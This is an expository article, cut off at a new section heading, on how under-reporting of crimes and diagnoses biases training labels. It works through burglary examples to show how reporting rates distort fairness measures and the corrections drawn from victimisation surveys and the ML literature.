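# Correcting for under-reporting before applying fairness penalties: what victimisation surveys imply for biased training labels

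## Unreported outcomes, training labels and fairness penalties

Many risk models learn from official records of crimes, arrests or diagnoses. These records omit events that nobody reported or no official wrote down, and they may omit more events in some groups of people than in others. Criminologists have tried to measure unrecorded crime since the 1960s, chiefly through victimisation surveys, which ask a random sample of people what crimes they suffered and whether anyone told the police. Machine-learning researchers have developed fairness penalties, extra terms in a model's training objective that discourage differences between groups. These omissions become relevant to fairness penalties when someone applies a penalty to records that are more complete for one group than for another.

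Suppose two districts each have 10,000 households and 1,000 burglaries in a year, with no household burgled more than once. The police database records 600 of the burglaries in district A and only 300 in district B. A model trained on the database will estimate the yearly risk at 6% in A and 3% in B, although it is 10% in both. If the city subsidises better locks in proportion to the predicted risk, B gets half as much as A. A developer who tests the model against later police records will not find the error, because those records miss burglaries at the same rates.

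The true outcome, Y, is whether the event happened. The model trains on the recorded label, S, which equals 1 only if the event happened and reached the database. The reporting rate, c, is the share of true events that are recorded, and c_g is the rate in group g. Here c_A is 0.6 and c_B is 0.3.

### From event to label

A burglary becomes a label only if someone reports it and an official then records it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024) describes how crimes go missing at both steps. Victims and witnesses make around 80% of the reports that reach police, and officers on the scene make about 6%, so the database depends heavily on whether the public chooses to call. The most common reason for not calling used to be that the crime was trivial or caused the victim no loss, but more recently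 it has been that the police could do nothing. Wu and Frias-Martinez also cite an account of Kensington, where police tended to reject complaints from the white working class and residents of racially mixed areas were less willing to complain at all, so crimes against both groups were under-recorded.

Losses at the recording stage can be large, and they change over time. HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, estimated that forces recorded 80.5% of reported crime in 2014 and 94.8% in 2025. If victims had told the police about half of all crimes in both years, the overall reporting rate would have risen from 40% to 47%, and recorded crime would have risen by 18% even if the number of offences had stayed the same. The rate c covers both stages, but a victimisation survey usually measures only the first, in which victims report crimes to the police.

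Police also record some offences that they find by looking for them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) lists policing intensity, trust in institutions, access to reporting channels and local classification habits among the factors that may affect the geographic pattern of recorded crime. A model trained on these records may learn the effects of those factors along with patterns in crime itself.

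### The dark figure and the first victim surveys

Criminologists call the missing events the dark figure. Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, defined it as occurrences that count as crimes by some criteria but do not appear in the statistics of the agency whose data one is using. They described a long dispute between "realists", who wanted statistics to cover as much actual crime as possible, and "institutionalists", who held that crime has a valid meaning only through society's organised response to it, so that it makes little sense to speak of a true count behind the official one. Anyone who corrects training labels sides with the realists, since the correction presupposes that Y exists. But Biderman and Reiss also gave a warning that realists still need, which is that the crimes a new source selects matter more than how many it reveals. A source that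 uncovers hidden crime mainly in district A would make the comparison with district B worse.

Victimisation surveys grew out of dissatisfaction with police figures. According to the National Research Council's *Surveying Victims* (2008), most knowledge of American crime in the late 1960s came from local police agencies, which sent the FBI monthly totals in seven categories. The totals contained no information about victims, and many people feared that police departments manipulated them. A crime commission set up by President Lyndon Johnson in 1965 therefore paid for a survey of 10,000 households. It concluded that people reported to police only about a third of burglaries, half of aggravated assaults and larger thefts, and two thirds of robberies.

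Ennis (1967), in *Criminal Victimization in the United States*, the report on that survey, found that nearly half of the crimes went unreported, though the mix of crime types roughly matched the police statistics. The match cannot have been very close if burglary counts had to be multiplied by 3 and robbery counts by 1.5. The surveys also missed crimes, since being a victim is a rare and often forgettable event. Biderman (1967), in *Surveys of Population Samples for Estimating Crime Incidence*, judged that the first surveys captured people's experiences selectively and incompletely. He also found signs that many complaints to the police never reached the published figures, which is another example of recording loss.

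When the Census Bureau held a planning conference for a permanent victimisation survey, the proposed goals included an independent calibration of the police figures and an index of changes in people's reporting behaviour, both of which are needed to correct training labels. According to Eckroth's *Historical Perspective on the National Crime Victimization Survey*, the National Crime Survey began in July 1972 with 72,000 households and 15,000 businesses. It took its present name, the National Crime Victimization Survey, in 1992. Local police planners are among the people most likely to use a crime model, but an internal document from about 1976, quoted by the National Research Council, called the survey unsuitable for informing them about crime in their own jurisdictions.

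### What the records can settle

If every recorded event really happened, then for each group

P(S = 1 | g) = c_g × P(Y = 1 | g)

or in words, the recorded rate is the true rate times the reporting rate. To get back to the true rate one multiplies the recorded rate by the correction factor, 1/c_g. For district B that is 3% × 1/0.3 = 10%.

The records give only the product of the true rate and the reporting rate. District B's 3% fits a true rate of 10% and a reporting rate of 30%, but it fits 5% and 60% equally well, and ten more years of the same records would not decide between them. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind available would settle its value, and neither rate is identified here. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, make the same point about machine learning, where a rare outcome and a low chance of labelling explain a missing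 label equally well. *Urban Representation Learning* looks for areas whose crime records diverge from those of similar areas. Because it uses no outside data, it notes that finding such a divergence does not amount to estimating the missing crime.

A victimisation survey provides an outside estimate of the reporting rate. An analyst without one has to make further assumptions about how reporting works, or run a sensitivity analysis that recomputes the result over a range of plausible reporting rates.

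### Blank fields and false noes

Researchers usually classify missing data by what makes a value go missing, following Rubin (1976). *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains his three categories using a faulty weighing scale, and they apply to crime as follows.

- Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of going missing. A disk failure that wipes one burglary report in ten, wherever the burglary took place, would be an example.
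- Data are missing at random if that chance is the same only within groups that the observed data define. Suppose victims in district B report half as often as victims in A, every burglary within a district has the same chance of reaching the database, and the file gives the district.
- Data are missing not at random if the chance varies for reasons that the data do not contain. Victims may report a burglary mainly when they are insured, and the file may have no column for insurance. The remedies are to find more data on the causes, or to work through what-if scenarios.

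In the second example, reporting is constant within a group, meaning that every true event in the group has the same chance of being recorded, whatever its other features. A single correction factor per group gives the correct risk for every member only under that assumption. If insured households in district B report a larger share of events than uninsured ones, a factor of 1/0.3 can still give the correct total for the district but the wrong risk for nearly every household in it.

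Criminologists have long used Rubin's categories for incomplete files; Riedel and Regoeczi (2004), in *Missing Data in Homicide Research*, apply them to records of killings. If a homicide file has no entry for the offender's age, the analyst can see that the value is missing. But a household with an unreported burglary appears in the training data with S = 0, just like a household that nobody burgled, and a standard learning algorithm treats both zeros as equally firm evidence that no burglary occurred. Bekker and Davis point out that the analogy with missing data is imperfect for a related reason. Every true negative also lacks a confirmed label, so whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Labels can be missing completely at random only among the true events.

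Statisticians would describe S as a misclassified version of Y with errors in one direction, because S is 0 for a share 1 − c of true events but never 1 for a non-event. Computer scientists speak of learning from positive and unlabelled examples, where S = 1 marks a known positive and S = 0 means that Y is unknown. Medical records have this form because they list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but seldom those that a patient doesn't have. Many people with diabetes, for example, have no diagnosis.

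Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out what follows if reporting is constant. For a case with features x, the chance of a recorded label is the chance that the event happened times the chance that it then got recorded. If the latter is the same c for every x,

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(S = 1 | x) / c

so a model trained on the records is wrong by a constant factor. It still ranks cases correctly, and someone who only wants to know the riskiest hundred households need not correct anything. With two reporting rates this comfort goes. A household in district A with a true risk of 10% gets a score of 6%, and one in district B with a true risk of 15% gets 4.5%, so the safer household comes out ahead.

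The same algebra gives the chance that an unrecorded case is a hidden event, which is (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a recorded label. If c is 0.5 and p is 10%, that chance is 11%. Out of 100 cases with these values, 20 are true events, of which 10 are recorded and 10 are among the 90 unrecorded cases. Elkan and Noto use this to reweight the training data by including each unrecorded case twice, in this example as a positive with a weight of 0.11 and as a negative with a weight of 0.89.

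They also show how to estimate c without an outside source, by averaging the model's scores over the labelled cases. On artificial data with a true c of 0.2, this method returned 0.1928. But it requires that the features make those cases near-certain positives, and no description of a household makes a burglary near-certain. If recorded victims had an average true risk of 20% and c were 0.5, the method would return 0.1, and the analyst would multiply the scores by ten instead of two.

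*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested how much one-sided label errors matter in practice by changing a share of the positive labels in standard datasets to negatives, for the disadvantaged group only. Changing even a small share had a sizeable effect on fairness, well above the effect of leaving members of the group out of the training data. In several datasets, the trained model caught as many true positives in the advantaged group as before, but fewer and fewer in the disadvantaged group.

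### Fairness penalties and the measures behind them

A model ordinarily trains by minimising its prediction error. A fairness penalty, also called a fairness regulariser, adds a term that grows with the gap between groups:

loss = error + λ × gap

When λ is zero, the model trains as usual, and as λ rises, it gives up more accuracy for a smaller gap. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such a loss to predict which kidney patients will progress to end-stage disease. Its error term is cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes. Its gap is the true positive rate in a reference group minus the rate in each disadvantaged group, with a separate λ for each. The paper contrasts this with a constraint, where the developer fixes the largest acceptable gap in advance. Every penalty has a mathematically matching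 constraint, but a penalty requires the developer to choose a trade-off rather than a limit.

It also matters whether the gap is signed or absolute. Nakamoto and colleagues use a signed difference, so with an extreme λ the model would give everyone in the reference group a risk of zero and everyone in the other groups a risk of one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses absolute differences, so the penalty cannot fall any further once the groups are level.

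Four measures of the gap recur. Write Ŷ = 1 when the model flags a case.

- Demographic parity requires that the model flag equal shares of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | g) is the same for every g.
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that the model catches true events equally often in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, g) is the same for every g.
- Equalised odds adds equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, g) must be the same for every g too.
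- Calibration requires that a risk score mean the same thing everywhere. Among cases with a score of 20%, 20% turn out to be true events, in every group.

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They objected that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when the true rates differ between groups, and that it permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other as long as both groups are selected at the same rate. They also noted a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group does not in general satisfy equalised odds, so a developer usually has to choose between the two.

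All of these measures except demographic parity refer to Y. Hardt and colleagues call Y the "true outcome" and assume that the training data contain it. Later papers often keep the formulas but call Y the label, as *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) does. The change of word makes no difference when records are complete. When crime is under-reported, however, the label is S, so a penalty for unequal true positive rates compares how often the model correctly predicts recorded events. Even with a demographic parity penalty, the error term in the loss still requires an outcome.

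### Penalise the records, or correct them first

A developer who has only recorded labels can apply the fairness penalty without correcting them first. Wu and Frias-Martinez describe this as using the crime data "as-is" and dealing with the bias in the predictions. One of their comparison models does this by penalising differences in predicted crimes per head between racial and ethnic groups. The alternative is to correct the counts or labels for under-reporting, train on the result, and only then add a penalty for any remaining gap.

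A correction helps the comparison between groups only if it uses different reporting rates for them. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates patrols in Baltimore, treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred, then filters them using the same reporting probability for every neighbourhood. It lists both choices among its limitations. Dividing every neighbourhood's count by the same rate leaves the ratios between them unchanged. In the opening example, a developer who knows each district's rate divides A's 600 burglaries by 0.6 and B's 300 by 0.3. Both come to 1,000, so there is no difference in average risk for a demographic parity penalty to reduce.

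## A worked two-group example: what a reporting rate does to each fairness measure

Districts A and B again have 10,000 households each and reporting rates of 0.6 and 0.3, but the true yearly risk of burglary is now 20% in both. Each district therefore has 2,000 burgled households. The police database contains 1,200 of them in A and 600 in B, so the recorded rates are 12% and 6%. Suppose a classifier works equally well in both districts. It flags 70% of the households that are burgled (a true positive rate, or TPR, of 0.7) and 10% of those that are not (a false positive rate, or FPR, of 0.1). In each district, it therefore makes 1,400 correct flags and 800 false alarms.

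This classifier satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds on the true outcomes, but the developer can test it only against the database. We assume for now that the reporting rate is constant within each district.

### The same classifier, measured on the records

Under-reporting does not change the true positive rate if the reporting rate is constant within each district. The recorded burglaries are then a random sample of all burglaries in the district, so the classifier flags the same share of recorded burglaries as of all burglaries. It flags 840 of the 1,200 recorded burglaries in A and 420 of the 600 in B, which is 70% in each district.

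The false positive rate does not survive, because the database mixes two kinds of household under S = 0. In A, 8,800 households have no recorded burglary. Of these, 8,000 really had none and 800 had one that never reached the database. The classifier flags 800 of the former and 560 of the latter, so the measured rate is 1,360 out of 8,800, or 0.155. In B there are 1,400 hidden burglaries, of which the classifier flags 980, and the measured rate is 1,780 out of 9,400, or 0.189. With π for the true rate, the general formula is

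measured FPR = [(1 − π) × FPR + π(1 − c) × TPR] / (1 − cπ)

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove a version of this for several models of biased data. In each of them, the error rates measured on biased labels are weighted averages of the true ones. Here the weighting is easier to see if h stands for the share of unrecorded households that had a burglary after all, which is π(1 − c)/(1 − cπ):

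measured FPR = FPR + h × (TPR − FPR)

In A, h is 9.1%, and in B it is 14.9%. A better classifier produces a larger false gap between the districts, because it flags more of the hidden burglaries and each of those flags counts as a mistake. A perfect classifier would have a measured false positive rate of 9.1% in A and 14.9% in B, while one that flagged households by coin toss would show no gap. Equal reporting rates are not enough to prevent a false gap, because h also depends on the true burglary rate. If both districts reported half of their burglaries but had true rates of 20% and 40%, the measured false positive rates would be 0.167 and 0.25.

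The developer may also check how often a flag is correct. In both districts, 64% of flagged households actually suffer a burglary, but the database records a burglary for only 38% of them in A and 19% in B, so flags in B look half as reliable as flags in A.

| Measure | True value, both districts | On A's records | On B's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary rate | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| Share flagged | 22% | 22% | 22% |
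| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.189 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 38% | 19% |

A risk score trained on the records is miscalibrated against true risk. Elkan and Noto's formula implies that each score equals c_g times the true risk. A household with a true risk of 50% gets a score of 30% in A and 15% in B, while a score of 15% means a true risk of 25% in A and 50% in B. The score would still pass a calibration test against next year's records.

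Scores that are too low also affect yes-or-no decisions. A learner that minimises its errors flags a household when an event is more likely than not. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives this threshold for labels that contain errors. If the only errors are missing events, a learner trained on the records flags a household when its true risk exceeds 1/(2c). That threshold is 83% in A and 167% in B. The learner never flags anyone in B, because even a household certain to suffer a burglary has only a 30% chance of a recorded one.

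### What each penalty does with these numbers

An equalised odds penalty would push training to close the measured gap of 0.035 in false positive rates. The classifier could leave B unchanged and flag another 306 households in A that will not suffer a burglary, which would raise A's measured rate to 0.189 and its true rate to 0.138. Alternatively, it could reduce B's measured rate to 0.155. To do that while keeping B's true positive rate at 0.7, it must cut false alarms there from 800 to 473, which requires better information about B's households than it has. If the developer simply raises the threshold in B, the classifier will miss more burglaries in the district where most already go unrecorded. Each of these changes would create a real difference in error rates between the districts to remove one that exists only in the recorded data.

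An equal opportunity penalty avoids this damage here because it compares only true positive rates, which the records give correctly. The penalty therefore stays at zero. This makes it the safest of the label-based measures, as long as reporting is constant within each group.

A demographic parity penalty is also zero for this classifier, which flags 22% of households in each district. During training, however, the error term still rewards predictions that match the database. A simple model illustrates this by predicting one risk for each district, with a loss equal to the sum of the districts' mean squared errors plus λ times the squared gap between the two predictions. Without the penalty, training on the records gives predictions of 12% and 6%. With it, the gap becomes 6/(1 + 2λ) percentage points, and the average stays at 9%. At λ = 1, the predictions are 10% and 8%. As λ grows, both approach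 9%, which is less than half the true risk in either district. With corrected labels, the model predicts 20% for both districts at every λ.

Equal predictions would divide a fixed budget for locks fairly only if the true rates were equal. If B's true rate were 40%, its recorded rate would be 12%, the same as A's. A model trained on the records would give the two districts the same average risk, so there would be no gap for a demographic parity penalty to reduce, and B would receive half of what its burglaries warrant relative to A.

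### Correcting the scores, the measures or the loss

A developer who knows the reporting rates can correct the scores after training by dividing each one by its group's rate, c_g. This is simple, but it magnifies the model's errors. A score in B that is two points too high becomes almost seven points too high, and a score of 35% becomes an impossible 117%.

The false positive rate needs its own correction, which comes from turning the earlier formula round:

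FPR = [(1 − cπ) × measured FPR − π(1 − c) × TPR] / (1 − π)

where π is the recorded rate divided by c. For both districts this returns 0.10. A developer who wants an equalised odds penalty should apply it to this corrected quantity.

It is also possible to correct the training loss itself. Write ℓ(1) for the loss that a prediction incurs if the household suffers a burglary and ℓ(0) for the loss if it does not. Natarajan and colleagues derive a modified loss whose average over the label errors equals the loss on the true labels. When the only errors are missing events, a household without a recorded burglary contributes ℓ(0) as usual, and a household with one contributes

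[ℓ(1) − (1 − c) × ℓ(0)] / c

This works because a burgled household contributes ℓ(1) on average. With probability c, the burglary is in the database and the household contributes the expression above. With probability 1 − c, the burglary is missing and the household contributes ℓ(0). The average is therefore ℓ(1) − (1 − c)ℓ(0) + (1 − c)ℓ(0) = ℓ(1). The subtracted term compensates for the unrecorded burglaries that the learner elsewhere treats as non-events.

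The price is variance. Suppose the model gives a burgled household a risk of 80%. With cross-entropy, ℓ(1) is 0.22 and ℓ(0) is 1.61. In A the household contributes −0.70 if its burglary is in the database and 1.61 if not. In B it contributes −3.01 or 1.61. Both pairs average 0.22 when weighted by the district's reporting rate, but B's values lie much further apart. In general, the variance that reporting adds for each true event is

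(ℓ(1) − ℓ(0))² × (1 − c)/c

The factor (1 − c)/c is 0.67 in A and 2.33 in B, and it would be 9 in a district that reported a tenth of its burglaries. So the correction is least precise for the group whose records are least complete. Similarly, Natarajan and colleagues' bound on how far a trained model can fall short of the best available one contains a term that can grow in proportion to 1/c, so a low reporting rate requires more data. The negative losses also let a very flexible model reduce its training loss without limit by memorising the recorded households and pushing their predictions towards certainty.

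For yes-or-no decisions, a gentler option is to keep the ordinary loss and weight its two kinds of error. Natarajan and colleagues show that the right weights are 1 − c/2 for missing a recorded event and c/2 for flagging an unrecorded case. These are 0.7 and 0.3 in A, and 0.85 and 0.15 in B. If one model serves both districts, the developer must also divide each household's loss by its district's c. Otherwise, true errors in B count half as much as true errors in A.

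### Where the correction goes wrong

All of these formulas need a reporting rate for each group. Suppose the developer has only the combined rate for the two districts, which is 0.45 because 1,800 of the 4,000 burglaries are in the database. Dividing by 0.45 gives estimated rates of 26.7% in A and 13.3% in B. This corrects the total, but A still appears to have twice B's risk, and the difference between them grows from 6 to more than 13 percentage points. The corrected false positive rates are 0.045 in A and 0.146 in B, a gap nearly three times as large as in the uncorrected records. A developer who plans to apply an equalised odds penalty would therefore do better to keep the uncorrected labels than to correct them with the combined rate.

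A separate reporting rate for each group helps only if it is accurate. Suppose the developer uses the right rate for A but 0.4 instead of 0.3 for B, a plausible error if the survey reached few of B's victims. B's estimated burglary rate is then 15% instead of 20%, and its corrected false positive rate is 0.135. This leaves a false gap of 0.035 with A, as large as before any correction. If the developer instead uses 0.25 for B, its corrected false positive rate is 0.068, so the gap reverses and the classifier looks too lenient in B. The developer can use the records to rule out rates below about 0.19, which would make B's false positive rate negative, but not to determine which rate between that and 1 is right.

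Correcting with each group's exact reporting rate still fails when reporting varies within a group. Suppose now that victims in each district report half of all burglaries. In A, every burglary has a 50% chance of reaching the database. In B, half of the burglaries are severe and half are mild, and victims report 80% of the severe ones and 20% of the mild ones. The classifier flags 90% of the households with severe burglaries and 50% of those with mild ones, so B's true positive rate is still 0.7.

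B's database contains 800 severe burglaries and 200 mild ones. The classifier flags 720 of the severe burglaries and 100 of the mild ones, so its measured true positive rate is 0.82 in B, compared with 0.70 in A. Both districts have a correction factor of 2, which gives the right burglary total for each but doesn't change the gap between the two rates. An equal opportunity penalty, harmless until now, would push the classifier to detect fewer burglaries in B or more in A. The measured false positive rate is misleading in the same direction, at 0.153 in B and 0.167 in A, so the classifier seems to serve B better by both measures.

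This happens because the classifier flags 82% of the recorded burglaries in B but only 58% of the hidden ones. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, study the same problem for people who reoffend without being arrested. They prove that the true miss rate is higher than the measured one unless the model detects hidden cases at least as easily as recorded ones, which they consider unlikely in practice. They propose a sensitivity analysis because the observed data generally cannot rule out even the extreme cases, in which the hidden offenders all have the highest scores or all have the lowest.

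If the database records how severe each burglary was, and a survey gives a reporting rate for each severity level, the developer can do better by weighting every recorded burglary by one over its own reporting rate. The 720 flagged severe burglaries then count as 900 and the 100 flagged mild ones as 500, which makes 1,400 out of 2,000 and restores the rate of 0.7. The corrected loss likewise uses each recorded burglary's own rate in place of c. The developer doesn't need to know the severity of the hidden burglaries, because the formula changes only what the recorded ones contribute.

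### Using a fairness constraint as the correction

Blum and Stangl (2019) argue in *Recovering from Biased Data* that the fairness term can correct for biased data by itself. They consider a disadvantaged group whose positive examples are missing from the training data or wrongly labelled as negative. They prove that a learner that minimises its errors on this data, subject to equal opportunity, can recover exactly the classifier that is best on the true labels. The learner does not need to know the reporting rate, so no survey is necessary.

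The proof requires strong assumptions. The advantaged group's labels must be correct. The best possible classifier must flag the same share of each group and have the same error rate η in both groups, for flagged and unflagged cases alike. It follows that the two groups have equal true rates. Every positive example in the disadvantaged group must also be equally likely to be mislabelled, which is equivalent to a constant reporting rate.

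Suppose η = 10%, A's records are complete, and B's reporting rate is 0.3. Of every 100 households that the best classifier flags in B, 90 suffer a burglary but the database shows only 27. An unconstrained learner can therefore cut its apparent errors on these households from 73 to 27 by flagging none of them. Under equal opportunity, it can reduce the true positive rate in B to zero only if it does the same in A. The database shows all 90 burglaries there, so dropping the flags raises the errors from 10 to 90. Dropping the flags in both districts would remove 46 apparent errors per 100 flagged households in B but add 80 in A, so when the districts are equally large, the learner keeps the correct classifier.

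When missing labels are the only fault in the data, Blum and Stangl's conditions reduce to a single inequality, where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population:

2r(1 − c)(1 − η) < 1 − 2η

In the example, the condition is 0.63 < 0.8, so it holds. The constraint would stop working if B held more than about 63% of the households, because the gain from abandoning B would outweigh the loss in A. The paper proves that the condition is tight and that when it fails, the learner flags nobody.

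They also find that equalised odds cannot recover the best classifier when labels are missing, because even a perfect classifier has a false positive rate above zero on the disadvantaged group's records. They dismiss demographic parity as well, but Sharma and Deshpande derive the exact conditions under which it succeeds. If missing labels are the only fault, those conditions simplify to the inequality above, so demographic parity recovers the best classifier whenever equal opportunity does. Sharma and Deshpande also relax the assumption that the classifier's errors are uniform, allowing the error rate to vary from case to case below a fixed limit. They extend the result to any data distribution if the classifier may decline to judge uncertain cases. They still assume that the advantaged group's labels are intact.

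The example at the start of this section violates two of the assumptions. A's records are incomplete, and the classifier is wrong about 36% of the households it flags but only 8% of those it does not. Measured against the database, it makes 1,720 errors in A and 1,960 in B. A classifier that flags nobody makes 1,200 and 600, and it satisfies equal opportunity because its true positive rate is zero in both districts. The constraint would therefore allow the learner to choose it, although true errors would rise from 1,400 to 2,000 in each district. Even if A's records were complete, the useful classifier would make fewer recorded errors overall only if B contained less than 31% of the households.

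The assumption of equal true rates is the most questionable. Blum and Stangl defend it for certain offences, citing evidence that some groups have very different arrest rates for alleged crimes that occur about equally often in each. If a developer knows that A and B have the same true rate, the recorded rates of 12% and 6% are enough to show, without a survey, that B's reporting rate is half of A's. Blum and Stangl's alternative method uses the same reasoning. It infers the labelling error by comparing the two groups, then gives the disadvantaged group's recorded positives more weight. But the model is usually supposed to find out whether the true rates differ, and where they might, the developer still needs outside evidence.

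### Constraints that do harm

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They prove that requiring equal true positive rates can make a classifier useless for a group with perfect labels. In their theorem, two groups differ only in that one has correct labels and the other has labels that flip at the same rate in both directions. A classifier that satisfies that requirement on those labels must flag events and non-events equally often.

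In one experiment on the Adult dataset, a collection of census records for predicting income, 30% of the labels for women were flipped and none for men. Without a constraint, the classifier had a false positive rate of 53% for women and 47% for men. When equal true positive rates were required, the false positive rates rose to 78% for women and 84% for men. Accuracy for men, whose labels were unaltered, fell from 80.4% to 73.0%.

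This does not contradict Blum and Stangl, because the labels are wrong in a different way. When events are only missing, the recorded positives are all genuine, so the true positive rate measured on them stays correct. False events distort that rate. If 30% of the labels in B were flipped in both directions, its database would contain 1,400 real burglaries and 2,400 false ones. The classifier flags 70% of the former and 10% of the latter, so the measured true positive rate is 0.32 instead of 0.70. To match the rate of a group with clean labels, the learner has to flag households indiscriminately. A developer should therefore check whether a database contains false events as well as omissions before relying on equal opportunity.

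In a second theorem, Wang and colleagues show that if a classifier satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels, its true gap is proportional to the difference between the groups' error rates. They are right to warn that a gap can remain, but their formula does not fit under-reporting. They derive it by assuming that once the recorded label is known, the classifier's prediction contains no further information about the truth. The classifier would then flag hidden burglaries no more often than other unrecorded cases, whereas under constant reporting it flags them as often as recorded burglaries. Their correction would put the true positive rates in the opening example at 0.48 for A and 0.34 for B, when both are 0.70. When events are missing from the records, the false positive rate needs correcting but the true positive rate does not.

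Wang and colleagues' broader experiments still support correcting the loss. They added errors in both directions, at rates from 10% to 55%, to the training labels of several datasets, trained logistic regressions with an equalised odds constraint, and tested them on clean labels. On Adult, the largest gap between groups was 0.5% after training on clean labels, 8.4% after training on corrupted labels without correction, and 1.5% after correction with Natarajan and colleagues' loss and the true error rates. Accuracy was 83.8%, 76.1% and 81.2% respectively. On arrest data with four groups, correction reduced the gap from 12.9% to 0.9%. The exception was a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records, where correction increased the gap from 2.7% to 11.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest high variance as the reason, and the factor (1 − c)/c is a reason to expect this problem in small samples. Because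 they changed the loss and the constraint together, we cannot tell from these experiments how much each contributed.

### Label bias added on purpose

Real databases seldom have a true label for every case, so researchers have studied the problem by corrupting good labels and testing models against the originals. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* did this for five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images, using models with no fairness penalty. Flipping 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels corresponds to a reporting rate of 0.8 for that group. On Adult, with women as the disadvantaged group, the gap in true positive rates was 0.08 with intact labels, 0.21 with 20% of the positives missing and 0.52 with 80% missing. On the NIH collection of chest X-rays, the gap at the same three levels was 0.01, 0.09 and 0.40. On Folktables, which has census data on employment,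 it rose only from 0.05 to 0.08 with 80% of the positives missing.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* traces this difference to how easily a model can infer group membership from the other features. It measures this by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AUC was above 0.99 for sex in the X-rays, 0.93 for sex in Adult and 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables. Missing labels did less damage as the researchers removed the most revealing features one by one. In six of eight comparisons, the gap was smaller when they left the disadvantaged group out of training entirely than when they included it with 20% of its positives missing, though the differences were often within the margin of error.

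Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, found the same pattern in medical images. They mislabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative. For each of eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the clean ones. Where the AUC for predicting group membership was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy on clean test data. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to tell apart, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

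In the burglary example, a model that can tell A from B learns to multiply risk by 0.6 in one and by 0.3 in the other. If nothing in the features distinguishes the districts, it can only learn the average, so a household with a true risk of 50% gets the same score in both districts, 22.5%, which is still too low. Removing the district from the features is therefore a partial defence, but it can also stop the model from learning real differences in risk between districts. Removing it achieves little if other features, such as house prices, reveal the district.

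Explicit fairness methods have a mixed record in these experiments. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) compared several of them on UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, at two levels of label bias. With ordinary training, the demographic parity gap was 0.062 at a bias of 0.2 and 0.252 at a bias of 0.4. FairBatch, which changes the mix of groups in each training batch to reduce unfairness, did not narrow the gap (0.082 and 0.254), and its accuracy was about five points lower at both levels.

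Biased labels also distort the measurement of fairness, and can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) compares the results of models that outline structures in medical images on gold-standard labels and on a lower-quality set that was less accurate for some age groups. The parity gap between age groups was 0.080 on the gold-standard labels and 0.106 on the biased ones. The paper calls this distortion the "biased ruler" effect. Here it exaggerated the gap, much as B's records exaggerate its false positive rate.

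In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, the same effect concealed a growing gap. The researchers used 30,000 face images, each with a mask marking the region the model should find. They shrank the masks on a share of the women's images only, then measured how well the model's output overlapped with the masks. When they raised that share from 50% to 75%, the gap in overlap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points on the altered masks. On the original masks, which a developer with biased labels would not have, the gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

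Shrinking a mask resembles under-reporting because it turns positive pixels into negative ones. The missing pixels all lie along the edge, which is closer to victims reporting severe burglaries but not mild ones than to a constant reporting rate within a group. A single correction factor for women's images would therefore not restore the lost edges.

The paper also tried an equalised odds penalty, computed from the altered masks, and a demographic parity penalty, which compares the model's average predictions for the two groups and uses no masks. When half of the women's masks were shrunken, the true gap was 5.5 points without a penalty, 5.6 with demographic parity and 5.7 with equalised odds. The penalties did better on a set of skin-lesion images, where they reduced the gap from 19.6 points to just under 14 but lowered average overlap by about two points. For the face images, dealing with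 the labels directly worked much better. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* trains a model to learn each group's annotation style separately, then has it outline every image in the style of the group with the cleaner masks. This reduced the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5, and from 21.0 to 8.9 when all of the women's masks were shrunken. Like Blum and Stangl's constraint, the method requires one group with trustworthy labels, and the paper recommends that experts inspect the data to decide which group that is.

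## The US victimisation survey: how precisely reporting rates are known by group

Every correction in the burglary example needs a reporting rate for each group. In the United States, the usual source is the National Crime Victimization Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts for the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS). The survey measures the national reporting rate for theft fairly well. For rape, or for violence against Black victims, the margins of error are so wide that estimates from two successive years can lead to quite different corrections.

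### From interviews to a reporting rate

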